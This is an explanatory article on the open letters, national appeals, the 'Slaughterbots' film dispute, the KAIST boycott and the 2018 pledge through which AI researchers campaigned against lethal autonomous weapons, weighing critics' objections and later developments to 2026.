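# Open Letters and Pledges by AI Researchers Against Autonomous Weapons After 2015

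## The 2017 letters to the United Nations and to two prime ministers

A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without a person deciding on the attack. An armed quadcopter that searched a district for people who matched a stored description, and killed them, would count. A drone that a pilot flies and fires by remote control does not count, and neither does a cruise missile that flies to a target an officer has chosen. The quadcopter example comes from the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), hosted by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit. AI and robotics researchers released the letter on 28 July at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. The signatories feared a global arms race and asked for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Meaningful human control is the standard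 that a person must really decide whom or what a weapon attacks, but the term has no agreed definition.

Governments discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty of 1981. Davis and Verbruggen, in *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, describe it as an umbrella treaty to which member states can add a protocol for each kind of weapon, as they did in the 1990s for blinding lasers. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. About every five years they hold a Review Conference, where they can agree to negotiate a protocol. At the conference of December 2016, after three years of informal talks on autonomous weapons, they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Indian ambassador Amandeep Singh Gill. Nineteen states already wanted a ban, but the group could only recommend measures, not negotiate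 a treaty. The United Nations' *Final report* (2017) scheduled ten days of meetings for 2017, starting in April or, failing that, on 21 August, and resuming on 13 November.

### The company founders' letter

On 30 May 2017 Matthew Rowland, the British ambassador who was to chair the CCW's meetings that year, cancelled the August session for lack of money, which cut the planned talks by half (Schmitt, 2017, *Money Woes Curtail ‘Killer Robot’ Talks*). Several states had not paid their dues. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons, put most of the blame on Brazil. Its *Diplomatic Efforts Falter* reported that Brazil had last paid its CCW contributions in 2010 and owed 86 percent of the arrears under four disarmament treaties. UN accounting also required all the money for a meeting to arrive beforehand. Human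 Rights Watch (2017) noted that Brazil paid at the end of September, a month too late.

Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW) in Sydney, had helped to organise the 2015 letter and sat on the committee of IJCAI 2017. He released a new letter when that conference opened in Melbourne on 21 August, the day the GGE had been due to meet in Geneva. For this letter he had approached the founders of robotics and AI companies. In IEEE Spectrum's *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, he said he wanted to show that the industry putting AI and robots into people's lives shared the researchers' concerns, and to push the talks along. He also said the public needed to know that the issue had stalled "for the want of a few hundred thousand dollars".

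In the Future of Life Institute's *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017), founders of AI and robotics companies said they felt "especially responsible" because others might turn their companies' technology into weapons. They welcomed the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) and offered it technical advice from their engineers. They also praised Amandeep Singh Gill's appointment as its chair, regretted the cancellation of its August meeting and urged the states to double their efforts in November. They wanted the talks to prevent an arms race, protect civilians from misuse of the weapons and avoid destabilising effects.

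The founders made their main argument in the letter's last six sentences. They warned that autonomous weapons threatened to become the third revolution in warfare, after gunpowder and nuclear arms, the two named in the 2015 letter. Wars would be larger than ever and move faster than people could follow. Despots and terrorists could use the weapons on innocent populations, and hackers could make them misbehave. The founders wrote that there was little time to act, because this Pandora's box would be hard to close once opened. They therefore implored the states to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers".

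The founders' argument is thin because they stated a fear without explaining how it would come about. In 2015 the researchers had at least argued that the weapons need no rare or costly raw materials, so every significant military power could mass-produce them cheaply, and that they would then reach the black market.

The founders' letter to the UN also never used the word "ban", but the UNSW press release did. The release, which FLI republished as the Future of Life Institute's *Killer robots* (2017), said that the founders urged the UN to address the weapons and "ban their use internationally". Conn (2017), writing for FLI, repeated the claim in *Leaders of Top Robotics and AI Companies Call for Ban*. A few journalists checked the text. Morris (2017), in *Elon Musk and AI Experts Call for Total Ban on Robotic Weapons*, described the letter as "more circumspect" than the release, although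 the article's own headline reported a call for a total ban. Simonite (2017), in *Sorry, Banning 'Killer Robots' Just Isn't Practical*, called the "ban" headlines misleading.

Some of the signatories said they wanted a ban. Walsh told IEEE Spectrum that an international ban was likely the best answer, and in the press release the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell called for a treaty against "vast swarms of lethal microdrones". But they were speaking for themselves. The sentence that all the founders signed would be satisfied by a treaty or, on a generous reading, by a code of conduct.

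When Walsh released the letter, 116 founders from 26 countries had signed it. By 25 August, 126 founders from 28 countries had signed, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company founders demand UN action on killer robots*, and in November UNSW put the count at 137. Elon Musk of Tesla and SpaceX received most of the press attention. Other signatories included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, founders of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, and Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of deep learning who had each founded a company. Hinton probably signed after the release, since Project Ploughshares' *Canadians among experts calling for UN action on killer robots* lists only Bengio and Ryan Gariepy as Canadian signatories.

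Gariepy was the first to sign. He was chief technical officer of Clearpath Robotics, a maker of unmanned vehicles in Kitchener, Ontario, and until that August the only company to have formally called for a ban. He had drafted its statement three years earlier. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Company pledges it won't develop killer robots* (2014) reproduces the statement and reports that the firm had 56 employees and that its clients included the defence departments of Canada and the United States. Clearpath intended to keep those clients and continue supplying autonomous vehicles for logistics, reconnaissance and search and rescue, but it would refuse to build systems in which no human makes the final decision on a potentially lethal action. The first company to oppose these weapons was therefore a military supplier that might have lost business by doing so. Few other signatories in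 2017 took that risk. One, for example, had founded Cafe X, which makes robot baristas. The letter also does not commit any signatory's company to anything.

Gariepy said in a statement from Clearpath Robotics (2017) that he had spoken of urgency in 2014 and that the UN discussions were still delayed three years later. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots immediately paired the letter with its own demand for talks on a new CCW protocol, a pre-emptive ban, by the end of 2018.

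### The Canadian and Australian letters

A week before the GGE's November session, researchers in two countries wrote to their own prime ministers, who could instruct their national delegations. In Canada, Ian Kerr, who held a research chair in ethics, law and technology at the University of Ottawa, led a group of five authors that also included Bengio, Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup. *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence* (Kerr, Bengio and colleagues, 2017) is addressed to Justin Trudeau and dated 2 November. The University of Ottawa (2017) announced it on 6 November with more than 200 signatures; The Independent counted 216. The list later passed 650.

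Walsh organised the Australian letter, UNSW's *An International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2017), to Malcolm Turnbull. It was released alongside the Canadian letter and has the same date. Walsh wrote in The Conversation that its 122 signatories were all faculty members working in AI and robotics, including about a dozen deans and heads of school. Belgian scientists sent their own government a similar call in December.

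The Canadians and Australians evidently worked from one draft. Both groups thanked their prime minister for investing in research and explained in the same words what AI research is. Each then asked him to make his country the 20th "to take a firm global stand against weaponizing AI" ("weaponising" in the Australian letter, as quoted in The Armidale Express' *AI experts call on PM to outlaw autonomous weapons*). Both groups said that weapons that remove meaningful human control sit "on the wrong side of a clear moral line". They asked the government to announce its support for a ban at the coming CCW meeting and to commit to working with other states on a new international agreement.

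The founders had avoided the word "ban" in August, but both November letters used it in their subject lines. In 2015 the researchers had asked for a ban only on "offensive" weapons. Kerr and his co-authors instead asked for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control and made no exception for defence, which on its face is a wider ban. They copied the founders' sentences about a third revolution in warfare and about wars too large and fast to comprehend almost word for word, and added that, as a result, machines would determine who lives and who dies.

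The letters to the two prime ministers appeal to national pride in different ways. The Canadians reminded Trudeau of the Ottawa Treaty, the landmine ban that foreign minister Lloyd Axworthy had initiated in 1996, and mentioned that Trudeau's father first brought Axworthy into the cabinet. The precedent was better than their one sentence on it suggests. Axworthy had taken landmines out of the CCW, where the consensus rule prevented a full ban, and the willing states wrote a treaty without the rest. In 2017, however, the Canadians were asking Trudeau to begin inside the CCW. The Australians pointed to their country's work against the spread of nuclear weapons, which is a less similar case because the non-proliferation treaty limits who may hold such weapons and lets five states keep them. They added that Australia's recent election to the UN Human Rights Council made the issue "even more pressing".

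Walsh listed the 19 states that already backed a ban, which included Algeria, Cuba, Egypt, the Holy See, Mexico and Pakistan but no member of NATO. Adding Canada or Australia would have changed the group's makeup considerably. According to Davis and Verbruggen, Brazil, Iraq and Uganda had brought the number to 22 by the end of 2017, but neither Canada nor Australia had joined.

The two organisers gave different reasons for their opposition. Kerr thought that handing life-or-death decisions to a machine crosses a moral line whichever side does it, and that "efficacy" could never justify it. Walsh mostly talked about consequences. In the near term, "stupid AI" worried him more than clever AI, because armies would give machines decisions that the machines could not make correctly. Later, as the machines improved, he thought they would become weapons of mass destruction, since "One programmer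 will be able to control a whole army." He took that warning to Geneva on 13 November, the same month that the film "Slaughterbots" showed a similar scenario. If machines became better than soldiers at telling fighters from civilians, as critics suggest they might, Walsh's near-term worry would fade but Kerr's objection would still stand.

### Objections and answers

Most critics in 2017 accepted that the weapons could be dangerous but doubted the remedy. *Killer Robots Drive Concern but Odds of Ban Less Clear*, a 28 August op-ed in The Cipher Brief from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, took the absence of the word "ban" from the founders' letter as evidence that they agreed on the danger but on nothing further. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof had judged the omission "clearly intentional". The op-ed's explanation is a guess, but a fair one, since a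 text that 116 business people must all sign tends to include only what none of them objects to.

Paul Scharre, who worked on military technology at CNAS, discussed the problem of defining autonomous weapons in a World Economic Forum article, *The trouble with trying to ban 'killer robots'* (2017). It is hard to draw a line between weapons that leave the decision to kill to a human and those that don't, because engineers have been automating weapons bit by bit for seventy years. A homing torpedo steers itself, but a person has picked its target. More than 30 nations use more autonomous systems to defend ships, vehicles and bases from incoming fire. People cannot react fast enough to stop an anti-tank missile, so a crew switches the system on, and it then finds and engages targets by itself while someone stands by to intervene. These systems are autonomous by most definitions, and few people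 want to outlaw them. The 2015 signatories had tried to exclude them with the words "offensive" and "meaningful human control", but Scharre complained that they defined neither term.

Walsh had already answered a version of this in *Why we should ban killer robots* (2015). He called the Phalanx, a gun that shoots down missiles aimed at ships, a good thing, and said that he and his colleagues wanted to ban only offensive systems. His example of an offensive system was the Samsung sentry robot in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. But a sentry that guards a border is a defensive weapon in the ordinary sense of the word. It differs from the Phalanx in that it shoots at people. Walsh's answer would have worked better if the researchers had written "anti-personnel" rather than "offensive" in 2015.

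When IEEE Spectrum asked Gariepy whether a purely technological ban was realistic, he conceded that he had not found any feature that both turns a semi-autonomous weapon into a fully autonomous one and is easy for an outsider to audit. This makes a treaty hard to verify, because the difference may be a few lines of software. He proposed building in auditable records of who looked at a situation and authorised the weapon to act, so that someone can be held responsible for the result. He thought the UN talks would be worthwhile even without a ban if they established that wars should not be fought with fully autonomous weapons.

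The CNAS op-ed questioned whether states would obey a ban. A medieval pope had failed to stop the crossbow, early twentieth-century diplomats had no more success with submarines, and Saddam Hussein and Bashar al-Assad both used chemical weapons despite a widely respected prohibition. A ban might even put law-abiding states at a disadvantage. Mary-Anne Williams, a roboticist in Sydney who had signed the 2015 letter, warned in Scimex's *Killer robots* (2017) that a ban could stop Australia from developing defensive robots and leave it exposed to those who ignored the rules. A second op-ed, which CNAS (2017) carried during the November session, called a binding treaty "almost inconceivable" because any one of the 105 CCW members that had not endorsed a ban could veto it.

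Walsh replied that bans need not be perfect, and that even a "partially effective ban" was worth having. Anyone can still build blinding lasers, but they stayed off the battlefield after the CCW protocol. He attributed this to stigma, saying that no arms company would sell one. Landmines still exist, but states have destroyed 40 million of them since the Ottawa Treaty. The op-ed in The Cipher Brief also counts both bans as successes, but it makes success depend on a clear understanding of which weapons are forbidden. A laser built to blind, or a mine set off by a footstep, is easy to recognise, and stigma also depends on people recognising the weapon. Without a better definition of autonomous weapons, Walsh's two best precedents give limited support to his case.

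Other objections concerned the machines' performance. Anthony Finn, who directed a defence research institute at the University of South Australia, pointed out in the Scimex collection that the laws of war demand reasonableness, not perfection. He argued that autonomous weapons might reduce accidental deaths, as he thought guided weapons had, so they should not be unlawful in themselves. Walsh had cited leaked documents on American drone strikes in which nearly nine out of ten people killed were not the intended target, and predicted that a computer would do worse. The figure is weak evidence for that prediction because it measures how badly human operators did. His stronger argument was that nobody yet knew how to program a machine to tell combatants from civilians or to act proportionately.

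Scharre distinguished questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a person is holding a rifle or a rake, from judgements, such as how many civilian deaths are proportionate to a military gain. A machine might learn to answer the first kind. Even if machines learned to make the judgements too, Scharre wrote, people would still have to ask whether they want humans to make some decisions for reasons unrelated to competence, a position close to Kerr's. He preferred a principle about the human role in killing to a ban on a class of weapon, because the principle would not go out of date as fast when technology changed. He also suspected that "meaningful human control" had become contentious among diplomats because campaigners kept treating it as another name for a ban.

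The one sustained attack on the science came a few months later, in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"* (2018), by the French computer scientists Ganascia and Tessier and the American philosopher Powers. It responds mainly to the 2015 letter but also to the founders' letter, and several of its criticisms apply to both. It disputes the "third revolution" claim, for example, arguing that gunpowder and the atomic bomb multiplied firepower, whereas autonomy only increases the distance between soldier and target, which makes the bow and arrow a better comparison. This objection doesn't address Walsh's claim about the programmer and the army, which concerns how many weapons one person can direct.

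Ganascia and colleagues had a stronger objection to the comparison with chemists. The 2015 signatories had written that most chemists have no interest in building chemical weapons. Ganascia and colleagues replied that German and French chemists developed mustard gas and phosgene in the First World War, and that the prohibition came from public horror afterwards. They also found a tension in the proliferation argument, since weapons that only a major power can afford to develop will not soon be as cheap and common as Kalashnikovs. They partly answered this objection themselves by observing that civilian technology firms had moved ahead of the arms industry, and that copying is easier than inventing.

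They also found that the 2015 letter's definition, weapons that "select and engage targets without human intervention", comes from a 2012 US Defense Department directive. The letter leaves out the second half, which expressly included weapons that a human supervises and can override. The full definition covers the ship defences that Walsh wanted to keep. The three critics misread the same directive as a ten-year moratorium and concluded that a ban already existed. The directive actually required senior officials to review such weapons before anyone developed or fielded them.

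The critics mainly argued that the feared weapons would be hard to build. To attack lawfully, a weapon would need a mathematical description of its surroundings and the people in them, and would have to determine whether a strike was discriminate and proportionate. Existing systems matched radar signals and images of large objects, such as tanks and airbases, against a library, and could not tell whether civilians were nearby. The critics argued that if humans cannot distinguish child soldiers from children playing at war in a photograph, no training data will teach a machine to do it. They expected such difficulties to delay the weapons, "perhaps indefinitely". They also listed face recognition as an unsolved problem, although phones were already using it to unlock for their owners.

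These arguments show why a lawful autonomous weapon is hard to build, but they apply much less to an unlawful one, such as Walsh's "stupid AI". The critics themselves remarked that a criterion such as "target is moving" requires no AI, and that people who wage dirty wars may not care whom they hit.

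## The film "Slaughterbots" and the dispute over its realism

By 2017 Stuart Russell had spent years telling governments that anyone who did not care about the laws of war could soon build autonomous weapons. He had addressed the CCW as an AI expert in 2015, given dozens of talks and led a delegation of scientists to the White House. Then a very senior US Defense Department official told him, in all seriousness, that the department's experts saw no risk of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the software that turns on humanity in the Terminator films. Russell had never worried about that. He told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that if this official did not understand what the researchers meant, probably nobody else did, and that a video would make it clear.

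Russell wrote a one-page treatment and happened to meet people at the effects company Space Digital who could film it. Not much of the treatment survived. The company suggested showing a chief executive's product launch, and Russell thinks it also supplied the title, one of 10 or 15 candidates. The team had been calling the machines "drones" for want of a better word, which upset American officials, who did not want their remotely piloted aircraft drawn into treaty talks. FLI paid for the production once everyone had roughly agreed on a script. All the drones are computer-generated, even the one in the chief executive's hand.

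The film lasts just under eight minutes. The head of a fictional company, StratoEnergetics, shows off a palm-sized quadcopter that recognises faces, takes evasive action and kills a mannequin. He tells an applauding audience that nuclear weapons are obsolete and that a $25 million order of his drones could kill half a city. News reports then describe how unknown attackers have used the drones to murder members of Congress and student activists. At the end Russell appears as himself and says that the film "shows the results of integrating and miniaturizing technologies that we already have". The makers also set up a website for StratoEnergetics. A critic at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, counted it as part of a "multimedia shock campaign" in *Why the Effort to Ban "Killer Robots" in Warfare Is Misguided*. Many of Russell's colleagues in AI thought the product launch was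 real.

Sources give different release dates for the film. *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley, gives 12 November, while the Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots* (2017) gives 13 November. The earlier date can only refer to the online release, because the GGE's session in Geneva opened on Monday 13 November. Russell (2022) recalled that the film premiered at that meeting, and according to Big Think the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots hosted the event. The screening therefore took place in the week of 13 November, most likely on the opening day, since the film was online by then.

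The Russian ambassador angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, and said such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. Campaigners from Human Rights Watch and 20 Nobel peace laureates had similarly said that states could develop them within 20 to 30 years, but Russell's colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops".

Crowder counted hundreds of thousands of YouTube views by 5 December. CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017) reported more than two million by 22 December. *Drone Swarms*, a US Air Force study, gives a figure of more than 70 million across several social media platforms by the end of 2018. Russell was also pleased that stills from the film gradually replaced the Terminator in press illustrations.

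### The mass-destruction argument

Russell wanted the film to show that autonomous weapons turn into weapons of mass destruction because "you can launch as many as you want". In the Future of Life Institute's *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), he said that "when you have scalable death, you have a weapon of mass destruction". He reasoned that an army flying drones by remote control needs roughly one trained person for each, which limits how many it can use at once, whereas software can do the pilot's job and costs almost nothing to copy. He compared this with Google, which can serve a billion customers without a billion employees because more customers only require more computers. Similarly, someone whose software can find and kill one person can kill a thousand by buying a thousand times the hardware. The hardware also becomes smaller and cheaper when no human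 has to ride in it or carry it.

Russell thought these weapons were more dangerous than nuclear ones in some ways. A nuclear attack crosses an obvious threshold, but an attacker with drones could go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing one. The drones would leave buildings standing, and their owner could choose victims by age, sex or ethnic group.

The argument is right that the pilot is a bottleneck. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies drones and unconventional weapons, said in the same discussion that people cannot manage huge numbers of drones and that this had been the main limit on scale. The "as many as you want" part of the argument is weaker, because somebody still has to build, store, move and launch the drones. A state could do all that, but most terrorist groups would struggle.

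Kallenborn also calls armed, fully autonomous swarms weapons of mass destruction, but partly for a different reason. In an article for West Point's Modern War Institute, he argued that they could exceed any threshold for mass casualties. In the 2021 discussion, he added that swarms, like chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, can cause harm that their users cannot control. Drones in a swarm share information, so one drone's mistake could spread to 10,000 others. He worried that a swarm would hit the wrong people, whereas the film is frightening because the drones hit exactly the people their owner chose.

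Russell wanted to show governments that cheap weapons of mass destruction would threaten their own security, an argument that does not depend on their conscience. He had come to regard the campaign's early emphasis on accidents, such as a robot shooting children playing with toy guns, as a strategic mistake. His precedent was a 1966 letter in which American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread. President Nixon became convinced that these weapons would make the United States less secure and gave them up in 1969. When Russell first tried the argument in Geneva in 2015, it made him popular with the ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela but not with the Americans or the British.

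In December 2017 he told Crowder that the weapon in the film required good engineering but no research breakthrough. He said it would probably be easier to develop than the chip for a self-driving car, because a car has to be far more reliable, whereas a slaughterbot that worked half the time "would be fine". He guessed that a crash programme like the Manhattan Project could mass-produce such weapons in less than two years.

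Russell still thought a treaty worthwhile. Anyone can find recipes for chemical weapons on the web, he said, but nobody mass-produces them because of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Chemical companies have to check who their customers are and report large orders, and he wanted drone makers to do the same. Terrorists could still make a few autonomous weapons, he said, but for a few dozen drones they might as well use human pilots, who were better at the job. Autonomy becomes necessary only with tens of thousands of drones, and a treaty could keep such quantities off the market. But he put the odds of a ban by the end of 2027 at "less than 50/50" and thought something weaker was more likely, such as an informal moratorium or a ban on anti-personnel weapons only.

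If the main danger of autonomous weapons is that they can be used in large numbers, a partial ban makes sense. In late 2019 Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and president of FLI, invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house in Boston. They considered a treaty that would set a minimum size for such weapons, modelled on the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, which banned exploding projectiles below 400 grams. The major powers could keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and aircraft, but nobody could have swarms of small drones that kill people. Russell thought this better than nothing, but objected that it would concede that machines may decide whom to kill, and that manufacturers would keep pushing against the size limit. He wrote that a total ban had the advantage of moral simplicity. He had set out to argue for a ban on grounds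 of self-interest, but those grounds alone supported only a partial one.

### Scharre's four assumptions

Paul Scharre, who had led the working group behind the Pentagon's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, wrote the best-known criticism of the film. On 22 December 2017 he wrote that it worked well as propaganda but failed "miserably" as an argument for a ban. He accepted that the technology existed. The Swiss government's drone centre later tested the film's charge on a model head and concluded that a victim would have very little chance of surviving. Scharre disputed four other assumptions in the film, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes in full: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence against them works, that governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can carry out large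 coordinated attacks. He considered these "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful".

Russell, Tegmark, Anthony Aguirre and Ariel Conn replied in January 2018, contesting all four. According to Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, they argued that states may have reasons to build large drone forces, that defence is hard, and that terrorists could obtain many drones and coordinate them. Scharre responded that February in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (CNAS, 2018). He remarked that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about what will happen, and that such disagreements have as much to do with politics and institutions as with engineering.

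Most of the film's plot depends on mass production, because terrorists could steal or buy thousands of drones only if someone had already made them. Kallenborn listed Russia, China, South Korea and Britain among the states developing swarms. India showed 75 drones at an army parade and said they were autonomous, although Kallenborn doubted how far they worked together. Since 2022 Russia and Ukraine have used small attack drones in enormous numbers, but mostly against soldiers and equipment, and mostly with a pilot in control. Scharre had objected to the idea that governments would build such drones as weapons of mass destruction, and on that point the evidence still favours him. However, if an army one day has a large stock of autonomous drones for the battlefield, only its orders will prevent it from using them for a massacre.

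Scharre was most scornful of the claim that nothing could stop the drones. He wrote that the US government was already developing ways to bring down small drones, including gunfire, jamming, hacking and nets, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. Russell had told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasure. He said that a Navy laser could bring down only one fairly large drone at a time, and that friendly drones would have to be waiting almost everywhere that someone might attack.

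Russell and Scharre both overstated their case. Drones that hunt other drones do exist. Undark's *The Technology for Autonomous Weapons Exists. What Now?* (2024) describes a 2021 trial in the Utah desert in which Fortem Technologies sent its DroneHunter after a single aeroplane-shaped target, a much easier task than stopping a swarm. Jamming works on drones that need a radio link to a pilot. As Kallenborn pointed out, this gives armies a reason to build drones that need no link, so one of Scharre's countermeasures encourages the kind of weapon that Russell feared. Chicken wire can protect a window, but it doesn't protect people when they go outdoors. In July, Choussat (2026) was still discussing the limits of counter-drone technology in the newsletter AI Frontiers.

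Scharre and his opponents disagreed less about terrorists than they seemed to. He thought the technology for turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons was "already too ubiquitous to stop", and Russell had conceded much the same about small quantities. They differed over large attacks with military-grade machines. Within weeks of the first exchange, unknown or irregular forces sent 13 homemade drones against a Russian air base in Syria (Turchin's figure is 31) and three remote-controlled boats against a Saudi-flagged oil tanker in the Red Sea. Scharre cited both attacks in his rejoinder and predicted more, with larger numbers, greater autonomy and eventually swarming, though probably never on a scale that would justify calling them mass destruction. Armed groups from Yemen to Colombia have since used drones, and so far his prediction has held up. But he also conceded a good deal to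 his opponents in making it, since in December he had questioned whether terrorists could coordinate large attacks at all, and by February he expected them to learn.

Whether terrorists could get military-grade machines depends on how well states guard them and control their sale. Russell notes that the Kargu, a Turkish attack drone about the size of a dinner plate, appeared in Libya's civil war in 2020 despite a complete UN arms embargo. The drones served the Government of National Accord, however, so the case shows that a state could get round an embargo. It is weaker evidence that terrorists could buy thousands of them on a black market.

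Scharre also doubted that a ban would cover the weapons in the film, since they are "actually fairly discriminate". That would be a good objection to a treaty against indiscriminate weapons, but the campaigners wanted a treaty that required meaningful human control. Using the film's drones would violate such a treaty, however accurately they selected their targets.

In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that armies were automating step by step and that swarms were likely over the next several decades, but he was now more concerned about speed. Trading programs have caused stock-market crashes faster than humans could intervene, and he feared that opposing weapons might escalate a conflict in the same way, in a "flash war". The founders had warned the UN in 2017 about wars too fast for people to follow, so he now agrees with them on this danger.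 According to his interviewer, Rodriguez, he still thinks a total ban is unrealistic but proposes specific rules.

### The sequel and the weapons of 2026

FLI released a sequel, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, in late 2021, shortly before another meeting in Geneva. Jones (2021) explained in *Special Newsletter* that FLI made the sequel because critics had called the 2017 scenario unrealistic, but slaughterbots had since been used on the battlefield, according to FLI. The sequel promotes the International Committee of the Red Cross's recommendation for a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people. Such a treaty would separate weapons that target people from those that target missiles, a distinction the 2015 letter had tried to make with the word "offensive". FLI released another video on the subject in March 2025.

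The Future of Life Institute bases its claim about the battlefield largely on Libya. In *Real-Life Technologies that Prove Autonomous Weapons are Already Here*, the institute declared that "Slaughterbots are now here" and gave a Kargu-2 attack in the spring of 2020 as its first example. It cited a UN report as saying that no known human was "in the loop". Russell quotes the report as saying that the drones "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters, which leaves some doubt about whether someone at a distance approved the attacks.

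FLI had also widened the meaning of "slaughterbots". Jones applies the word to any weapon that uses AI to identify, select and kill people without human intervention. A Kargu that attacked by itself would fit that definition. But Scharre had been arguing about swarms of palm-sized drones that massacre civilians, and one contested attack on soldiers with a much larger drone is weak evidence against his argument.

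The technology has moved closer to the film since then. By July 2026, Choussat reports, armies at the front had fist-sized reconnaissance drones and semi-autonomous weapons, such as the Russian V2U, that could track people. Some microdrones were agile enough to hunt down mosquitoes. Choussat nevertheless described the arrival of miniature autonomous weapons as "looming". Russell's two-year estimate had long since passed, but he had assumed a wartime crash programme, and no government is publicly known to have started one.

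## The 2018 pledge not to build autonomous weapons, and what its signatories did next

Until the end of 2017, the researchers had asked governments to act. In 2018 they tried refusing to work, which they could do without anyone's permission. Their first target was a university in South Korea.

### The KAIST boycott

On 20 February 2018 KAIST, South Korea's leading research university, opened a Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence with the arms company Hanwha Systems. The Korean press reported that the two were "joining the global competition to develop autonomous arms". In early March Walsh began asking KAIST what the centre would do, but he got no answer for weeks. In Times Higher Education's *Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*, he said he had heard that it was working on four autonomous weapons, including a submarine.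 He also distrusted Hanwha because it had made cluster munitions, which more than 100 countries have agreed to ban.

Walsh then organised the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018), released on 4 April. Researchers from 30 countries, including Bengio, Hinton and Russell, said they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or join its research projects until Shin assured them that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons lacking meaningful human control. Walsh gave the number of signatories as 56 in his press release, but the letter lists 57 names, so he may not have counted himself. None of the signatories worked in South Korea.

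KAIST answered within hours, according to TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no*. Shin said that the university had no intention of developing lethal autonomous weapons, and he repeated the letter's wording about meaningful human control. The Taipei Times (2018) reported that the centre would work on command and control, navigation for large undersea vehicles, aircraft training, and object tracking and recognition. The researchers ended the boycott on 9 April (Conn, 2018, *AI and Robotics Researchers Boycott South Korea Tech Institute*). The GGE met in Geneva that week.

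Discover's *Boycott Threat Terminated 'Killer Robot' Project* has an overstated headline. Nobody outside KAIST established that such a project existed, and Shin denied that anyone had planned one. The boycotters had asked for an assurance rather than an inspection, so KAIST could keep both the centre and its partner. Some of the research KAIST described, such as object tracking, would also be useful in an autonomous weapon. KAIST removed the news of the opening ceremony from its website, and The Korea Times (2018) could not find out why.

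Still, the researchers got a public commitment almost as soon as they released their letter, when the diplomats had produced nothing comparable in four years. They had leverage over the university because its standing, unlike an arms company's, depends on visitors and joint projects.

### What the signatories promised

The Future of Life Institute organised the *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* with Walsh's help. Max Tegmark announced it on 18 July 2018 in Stockholm, where IJCAI was meeting jointly with its European counterpart, ECAI. The pledge begins with the moral argument that people should never leave "the decision to take a human life" to a machine, because machines would then make decisions "for which others – or nobody – will be culpable".

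The "others" might include an officer who answers for a killing that he neither ordered nor foresaw. "Nobody" would be culpable if the weapon killed the wrong person even though the officer, the programmer and the manufacturer had all done their work properly. A defender of the weapons could reply that an officer who releases an unreliable machine is guilty of recklessness, but that doesn't cover a machine that passed every test and then failed in a way nobody expected.

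The signatories also make what they call a pragmatic argument, that autonomous weapons would destabilise every country by "removing the risk, attributability, and difficulty of taking human lives". An attacker would lose no soldiers, could stay anonymous and would need few helpers. In Gizmodo's *Thousands of Top AI Experts Vow to Never Build Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and FLI, called such weapons the "perfect tool" for terrorists and rogue states. He thought that the military powers developing them might end up handing their own power to fringe groups. Russell had made the same appeal to self-interest. The signatories also warned that governments could link the weapons to surveillance systems and use them for oppression, a danger the founders had not mentioned in 2017.

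The signatories then call on governments to create "strong international norms, regulations and laws against" the weapons. This is looser than calling for a ban, since norms are not legally binding. Below the pledge, FLI listed the states that want a ban, but described the list as independent of the pledge.

Because such laws do not yet exist, the signatories say they will "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. This wording covers far more people than engineers. "Trade" includes dealers, "use" includes soldiers, and "support," which nobody defined, could include almost anyone.

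At the launch, FLI counted over 160 companies and organisations from 36 countries and 2,400 individuals from 90 countries (Conn, 2018, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge*). WHYY's *AI innovators take pledge against autonomous killer weapons* gave a figure of more than 170 organisations. Gizmodo described FLI's 160 as "AI-related companies", but they included University College London, the XPRIZE Foundation and several learned societies. Any figure of 150 or more companies at the launch needs correcting for the same reason. By April 2026, the pledge's page showed 5,218 signatures.

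Google DeepMind signed as an organisation. Its founders Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman signed as individuals, and so did Elon Musk and Jeff Dean, who then led Google's AI research. Google itself did not sign as an organisation, and neither did SpaceX or OpenAI, which Musk had co-founded.

### What would break the promise

Nobody checks whether the signatories keep the pledge, and FLI set no penalty for breaking it. The pledge has no end date, so those who signed in 2018 are presumably still bound by it.

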